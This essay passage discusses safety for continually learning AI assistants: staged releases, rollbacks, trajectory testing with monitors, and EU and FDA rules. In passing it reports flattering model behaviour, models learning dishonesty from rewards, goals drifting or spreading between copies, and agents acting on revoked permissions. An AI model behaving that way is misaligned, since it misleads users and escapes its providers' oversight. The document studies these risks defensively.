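In a staged release, a small group of users gets the new version first. This limits the damage from faults that are common and quick to appear, but it can miss rare ones. Suppose a serious fault occurs in one session in 10,000, and users have 100,000 sessions a day. If 1% of them get the new version, the chance of seeing the fault at least once in that group is about 10% in a day and 2% in five hours. A provider that retrains every five hours could combine a week's updates into one staged release, although its training data would then be less fresh. The provider also needs to look at more than user satisfaction, since the first users of the GPT-4o version that flattered people seemed to like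 it.

Slow effects call for the opposite arrangement, in which a random group of users stays on an old version for months. If the assistant gradually doubles Marta's interest in ready-made soup, comparing customers like her with customers whose version never promoted soup would reveal the change. Comparing this week's version with last week's won't reveal it, because both groups of customers have the same history.

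As the experiment on X's feed suggests, the comparison works only if the provider sets up the group before the influence begins. The held-back version must also stop learning, including from notes, or it will drift too. Users in the group miss improvements. The provider can reasonably withhold a better lentil recommendation from them, but not a fix for a fault that charges people twice.

### What a rollback restores

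When a fault gets past every test, the provider can restore an earlier checkpoint, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but it first has to find a good one. If the fault appeared in one of 144 releases and stayed, the provider can test the middle version, discard half the candidates and repeat, which takes at most eight tests. This search doesn't work for a gradual decline, because there is no first bad version. In that case, the provider has to decide how much decline it will accept and return to the last version within that limit.

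Restoring the weights leaves other effects of the faulty model in place:

- Notes that it wrote about users remain in the memory store.
- Its conversations remain in the training log, so the next update may teach the fault again.
- Models that have already trained on its answers may have picked up the fault, as GPT-5.5 seems to have done with the goblins.
- Orders it placed have arrived, and users may have changed their habits.

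A log that records which data and which version went into each update makes the first three much easier to fix.

Restoring an older checkpoint may bring back the influence of people who have since withdrawn permission to learn from their data. Restoring a complete backup could even give the assistant access to Marta's card again, months after she revoked it. The provider should therefore keep withdrawals and deletion requests outside the backup and reapply them before the restored system serves anyone.

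### Testing histories instead of versions

All these safeguards examine versions that already exist. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that testers should also study trajectories, meaning the paths that a system's behaviour can take as it learns. Their proposal has two parts, one before release and one after:

1. Evaluators run many copies of the system in a simulated environment, each with its own long history. They can write the inputs themselves, use simulated users who react to the system, or let the system choose what to do next.
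2. Each copy learns from its history as it would in real use.
3. At regular intervals, the evaluators pause the learning and test what the copy can do and what it tends to do.
4. The results show which kinds of behaviour the system can develop, how often ordinary use leads to bad ones, and how much effort an attacker would need.
5. The same data train a monitor to predict later behaviour from the system's current state and upcoming inputs. After release, the monitor warns the provider about systems that are heading for trouble or becoming hard to predict.

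To test Marta's assistant, evaluators could simulate 1,000 households for a year. In some, a person would change diet or revoke access to a card, and in others a seller would give false praise. Each simulated month, they would check whether the assistant still respected the revocations and compared prices honestly.

Pacchiardi and colleagues concede that two obstacles could make this plan fail. The first is chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially, as they do in the weather. If the difference between two nearly identical assistants doubled every ten sessions, it would be about a thousand times larger after a hundred. Forecasts would then be reliable only for a short time, even with perfect knowledge of how the system learns.

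The second obstacle is that a system may settle into any of several patterns of behaviour, depending on where it starts and what happens to it. However many simulated histories end harmlessly, a rare sequence of events could still lead to a harmful pattern. If 1,000 randomly chosen histories contain no failures, the failure rate under those conditions is probably below 0.3%, which still allows up to 3,000 failures among a million households. That estimate also doesn't cover attackers, who would look for histories that cause failures.

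Nobody knows how serious these obstacles are in practice. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a successful forecast of how a model's behaviour changes within one conversation, but the comprehensive simulations they want don't exist yet. They recommend starting with today's systems and designing future ones to be predictable. For example, a monitor could pause or reverse learning when behaviour becomes unpredictable, or developers could limit how much experience a system accumulates.

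Another option is an update rule that shrinks the differences between two copies of an assistant whenever both get the same new inputs. This would prevent chaos, but the copies would also gradually lose whatever was different about their pasts. Marta's assistant, for example, might forget a nut allergy that she mentioned once.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* discusses predictability in terms of two properties of updates. Updates are bounded if they can't take a system arbitrarily far from the version that testers examined, and legible if people can read what the system has learned. Both are matters of degree. A short file of notes is bounded and legible, while unlimited changes to the weights are usually neither.

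The analysis describes three ways in which a system's goals might change after release. First, its work may reward bad behaviour, much as paying people by the hour can make them less honest about their time. Second, it may notice that its goals conflict, reason toward a simpler set and save the conclusion. Third, a goal may spread from one copy to others through a shared store. The first has the most support, because experiments have shown that models can learn dishonesty from poorly designed rewards. The case for the second rests mostly on how people reason about ethics.

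If the updates are readable, a provider can search for such changes and delete them. But readability is only a partial safeguard, because agents in the experiments by Shen and colleagues still acted on revoked rules that were written in plain text. Memory also makes testing harder, because inventing months of connected experience, in which each note resulted from earlier ones, is much harder than inventing a large file of notes.

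### Rules for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act directly addresses learning after release, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 15 requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Providers must also take suitable measures against any loops that remain.

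Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, and a substantial modification normally requires a new assessment. Changes to a learning system don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documents for the first assessment. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

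The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. For instance, a plan might let a manufacturer retrain fracture-detection software on X-rays from new scanners, provided the software still finds a stated share of fractures. If that share is fixed rather than based on the previous version's performance, the plan also guards against bio-creep.

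Such plans suit a device with one purpose and a result that someone can check. A general-purpose assistant has neither, so its provider can't list in advance what millions of users will teach it or use a single score to check that it still works. The EU's feedback-loop rule also wouldn't normally cover a household shopping assistant, because grocery shopping isn't a high-risk use.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the strictest apply mainly to models trained with a great deal of computing power. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, points out that training compute becomes a less reliable measure if models gain abilities through use, and California's SB 53 has the same weakness. Audits before release become less informative for the same reason.

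Continual learning also makes responsibility harder to assign. In one of Wilf-Townsend's examples, a developer makes a model that doesn't discriminate, another company adapts it for insurance, and an insurance agent's everyday use unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent has little ability to detect the change, and the developer, who has the expertise, no longer controls what the model learns. Regulators could require someone to monitor every user's copy, but that would mean watching what people do with their assistants.

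This problem is smaller for shared updates, because the provider still chooses what goes into each release and can be held responsible for it. Even with per-user learning, the provider writes the rules by which the system learns. A change control plan for a general-purpose assistant could therefore regulate the learning process instead of listing its results. It would specify which data may enter an update, how far the system may move from a fixed reference, which tests of honesty, refusals and permissions it must still pass, and when learning has to stop. A regulator could enforce such a plan against a company that runs the model on its own servers, but not against someone who has downloaded the weights and keeps training them.
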